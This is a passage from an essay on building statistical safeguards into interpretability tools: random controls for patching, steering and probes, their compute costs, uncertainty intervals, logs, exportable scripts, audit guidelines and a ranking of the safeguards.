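| One cell with 99 controls, on 50 pairs | 5,000 | 4 minutes |
| Full sweep with 99 controls, on 50 pairs | 1,920,000 | 27 hours |

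A sensible tool would avoid the last row, for example by sweeping 50 pairs without controls, picking the strongest cell, and testing only that cell with controls on 50 new pairs. This takes 24,200 runs, or about 20 minutes. The new pairs matter because the effect in the strongest of 384 cells is probably inflated by chance on the first 50 pairs.

Users who want to test every cell need more than 99 controls per cell, because 99 can't give a small enough p-value after a Bonferroni correction. For 384 cells, the correction requires at least 7,679 controls per cell. Users can instead test the heatmap as a whole with fewer runs, by repeating the full sweep with each of 99 unrelated source prompts and recording only the largest effect on each heatmap. If the largest real effect exceeds all 99 of these maxima, the p-value for the whole heatmap is 1/100. For one pair, this takes 38,400 runs, or about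 half an hour.

Software can also save time within each run. A patch at layer 20 doesn't change the layers before it, so the tool can start from stored activations and calculate only the later layers. Over a full sweep across layers, this roughly halves the computation.

### The same idea for steering vectors and probes

For a steering vector $v$, the tool draws random directions $r$ and rescales each one to the same length:

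$$r' = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}\, r$$

It then steers with each direction on the same 50 prompts. With 99 random directions and the logit difference as the measure, this also takes 5,000 runs. Much more compute is needed if the model has to write text. The experiment on social events generated 100 stories per condition, so 99 random directions would have required 9,900 stories, and another model would have had to label them all. Using 19 directions would reduce the number to 1,900 but raise the smallest possible p-value to 1/20.

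The controls must also go through the same search as the steering vector. If a user tries eight strengths and keeps the best, the tool should try all eight with each random direction and compare the best results. If each control is tried at only one strength, the steering vector may score higher just because it had more attempts.

For a probe, the tool shuffles the labels and fits the probe again. This takes little compute, because the activations are already stored and the language model doesn't have to run again. Even 99 shuffles at each of 80 layers would take 7,920 small fits, which an ordinary computer can do.

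Shuffling the labels is a good way to expose a probe that has memorised its training data. With 300 sentences and 8,192 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly. A beginner who looks at accuracy on the training sentences will see 100% for both the real and the shuffled labels, so that score can't show whether the probe has learned anything that applies to new sentences. On new sentences, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%.

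But shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the untrained BERT network. A probe trained on shuffled labels would have scored about 50% on new reviews, and the real probe would have done better by detecting words such as "terrible". To reveal the problem, the tool must also run the sentences through untrained networks. With 300 sentences and 20 networks, that takes 6,000 runs.

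| Control | Error it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from unrelated landmarks | Any foreign activation would have had the same effect | The patch copies other information along with the city |
| 50 pairs of prompts | The result was a fluke of one pair | All the pairs share one misleading wording |
| Random directions of equal length | The push worked because of its size | The vector also changes other behaviour, or many different vectors work equally well |
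| Shuffled labels | The probe memorised its training data | The words alone reveal the label, or the model never uses the information |
| Untrained networks | The result didn't depend on training | The model learned the information but doesn't use it |

None of these controls can prove that a component is unimportant, because a redundant pathway can compensate when the component is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) notes this problem.

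### Intervals, logs, scripts and warnings

Once a tool has tested 50 pairs, it can compute an uncertainty interval with almost no extra work. If the average effect is 0.75 and the standard deviation is half that, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. Reporting the interval would fill a gap, since most projects in the MechEvalAgent study had no measure of uncertainty for their main results.

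Méloux and colleagues go further and recommend resampling the prompts, as they did in their own study, and routinely reporting how much a circuit changes. For a simple average, a tool can save the score for each prompt and resample those scores without running the model again. Circuits are harder because exact patching takes two runs per connection for each prompt. For GPT-2 small and 50 prompts, one exact calculation would take about 3.2 million runs. An interval around one of the usual fast estimates takes less computation, but it doesn't account for the difference between that estimate and the exact value.

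A log of every attempt protects against mistaking a lucky result for a real one. Suppose a user tries 24 settings, and one of them gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/100. If the attempts were independent and there was no real effect, the chance of at least one such result would be 21%. A tool could print "attempt 17 of 24" on the exported picture and link to the other 23. The log should also record the prompts, the exact version of the model and every default setting, because a later release may change the defaults. It can't record what the user tried in another tool.

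An exported script lets someone else repeat the experiment without clicking through the same menus. The script can still contain a bad choice, but a reader can find it there. Etemady and Roettger recommend a similar practice for statistics, keeping the text and code in one document so that authors don't copy numbers by hand. They also cite evidence that data-sharing policies make analyses more reproducible.

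Existing tools include some of these features. KnowledgeDebugger exports the parameters of each run, and CircuitKIT computes six checks on a circuit. Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server* describes a small tool that lets AI agents remove parts of a model and measure the effect. The tool returns each result as a structured record of the model, the prompt and the version of the output format. The same command gives the same result for the same model and prompt, so it works almost like a script. But each command analyses only one prompt, and the documentation describes no random controls. NeuronScope is hardly representative, since it had one star on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, compared with 2,882 for Anthropic's circuit-tracer.

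NeuronScope's output also includes a warning that its circuit command removes one component at a time and so can't detect interactions between components. An agent that reads the whole record will therefore receive this caveat along with the numbers. But a human reader will probably instead remember the promise of "the actual attention heads and neurons responsible" in the project's opening line.

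Published warnings about the factor-analysis defaults had little apparent effect. A warning inside the tool might work better, especially if it appears only when something is wrong. A message such as "This effect is smaller than 31 of 99 controls" is harder to ignore than a permanent notice that results may be unreliable. PatchLens already explains some parts of its display where they appear, but its trial didn't test whether these explanations prevent false conclusions.

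### What could go wrong

A passed check can make people trust a result too much. Statcheck, for example, checks whether reported p-values match their test statistics, so a paper can pass without correcting for multiple tests. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found a median of 11 significance tests per paper, yet only 0.3% of 30,717 papers mentioned the Bonferroni correction. With 11 independent tests and no real effects, there is a 43% chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. Statcheck can even flag a corrected p-value as an error, because it no longer matches the test statistic.

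Metacheck, a newer program that checks papers for good practice, shows a green light for each check a paper passes. Its developers write in *A Modular Approach to Research Quality* (2025) that such checks should not replace peer review. They also describe how citation counts became less informative once universities rewarded researchers for them. A green light for random controls could become less informative in the same way. Users might choose whichever controls are easiest to beat, such as activations from nonsense text, and report only that the patch passed.

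A tool can reduce this risk by setting the type of control in advance and showing the results of the comparison. A result such as "Beat 97 of 99 unrelated landmarks on 46 of 50 pairs" gives readers more to question than a tick does, though some users will still treat it as a simple pass.

A standard default can also spread one mistake to everyone who uses it, as happened in brain imaging. Experts may also disagree about which default is the mistake, as they do over Welch's test.

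Developers can test a shared default before releasing it. Lan and colleagues point to InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks whose circuits are known. A developer could run the control on 100 components that do nothing in these networks. At a 5% threshold, about five should pass, so 40 passes would reveal a fault before any user relied on the control. If every result carried a version number, people could also find the studies affected by a later correction, which private scripts don't allow.

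The third difficulty is computing time, since a hundredfold increase would be a serious burden for a free service that hosts models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The tool could run controls only when the user exports a result, since most clicks are exploratory. It could also run them one at a time and stop once ten have matched or beaten the real patch. Promising results would still get all 99 controls, but a patch that is no better than a typical control would usually need only about 20, which saves four fifths of the work.

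### Guidelines and a shared place for reviews

Some errors need a person to find them. Lan and colleagues propose ten steps for auditing a patching study:

| Step | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Define the behaviour and the hypotheses | A person |
| Collect the model version, code, prompts and settings | The tool |
| Check that the prompts are relevant | A person |
| Check that the corrupted prompt is realistic and changes the answer | Both |
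| Check that the metric fits the hypothesis | A person |
| Check that the patch is in the right place for the claim | A person |
| Run the clean and corrupted prompts without a patch | The tool |
| Repeat some of the published results | The tool, given a script |
| Try other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts | The tool |
| Review the interpretation and its limits | A person |

They illustrate the steps with an imaginary study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study passes every check until the auditors look at its metric, the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference, several of the supposedly important components have little or no effect, and the central claim no longer holds. Random controls scored with the original metric might well not have revealed this. A tool that displayed both metrics would have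 shown the disagreement, but someone would still have had to decide which metric fitted the claim.

Lan and colleagues ask for minimal guidelines that researchers can revise as evidence accumulates, and warn that a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". They think people should test and refine an audit system in practice before anyone relies on it. They answer the objection that the field is changing too fast for standards by arguing that general methods such as patching and steering are likely to last, even if particular techniques don't.

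They also propose a public platform for results that rarely become papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Their example is an online comment about the circuit for the task with John and Mary. A researcher had tested the circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but someone who reads only the paper won't know this. On the platform, each claim would link to the evidence it depends on. If that evidence later failed, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

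The platform doesn't have users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be of little use without them. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so they propose giving reviewers public profiles to show employers, much as programmers show their code. This might work, since people already discuss interpretability papers on forums for free, but a profile helps a career only if employers value it.

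### Ranking the safeguards

The ranking below reflects how well the evidence shows that each safeguard would expose errors in this field.

| Rank | Safeguard | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random controls | They overturned an apparent finding about sentiment in BERT and changed the estimated effects of steering |
| 2 | Many prompts | The layer that seemed to hold the Eiffel Tower's location changed with the wording, and exact effects often vary by half their mean |
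| 3 | Exportable script | In social science, reanalysts usually reproduced results when authors had shared data and code |
| 4 | Uncertainty interval | Most of the projects in one audit lacked any measure of uncertainty, but a better display might not change their conclusions |
| 5 | Log of every attempt | The case rests on the arithmetic of repeated testing |
| 6 | Warning beside the result | Published warnings about statistical defaults seem to have had little effect |

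These rankings don't measure whether building a safeguard into a tool changes what people publish. The statcheck study comes closest to testing that, but editors had made the check part of peer review, so authors couldn't simply ignore it. Researchers can ignore a control that runs automatically in a browser unless a journal or reviewer asks to see the result.

Developers also have to consider computing time, which would put these features in a different order. A log and a script take almost none, so even weak evidence is enough to justify them. Running 99 controls for every click is much harder to justify, but running them once, for the result a user wants to publish, would usually take minutes.
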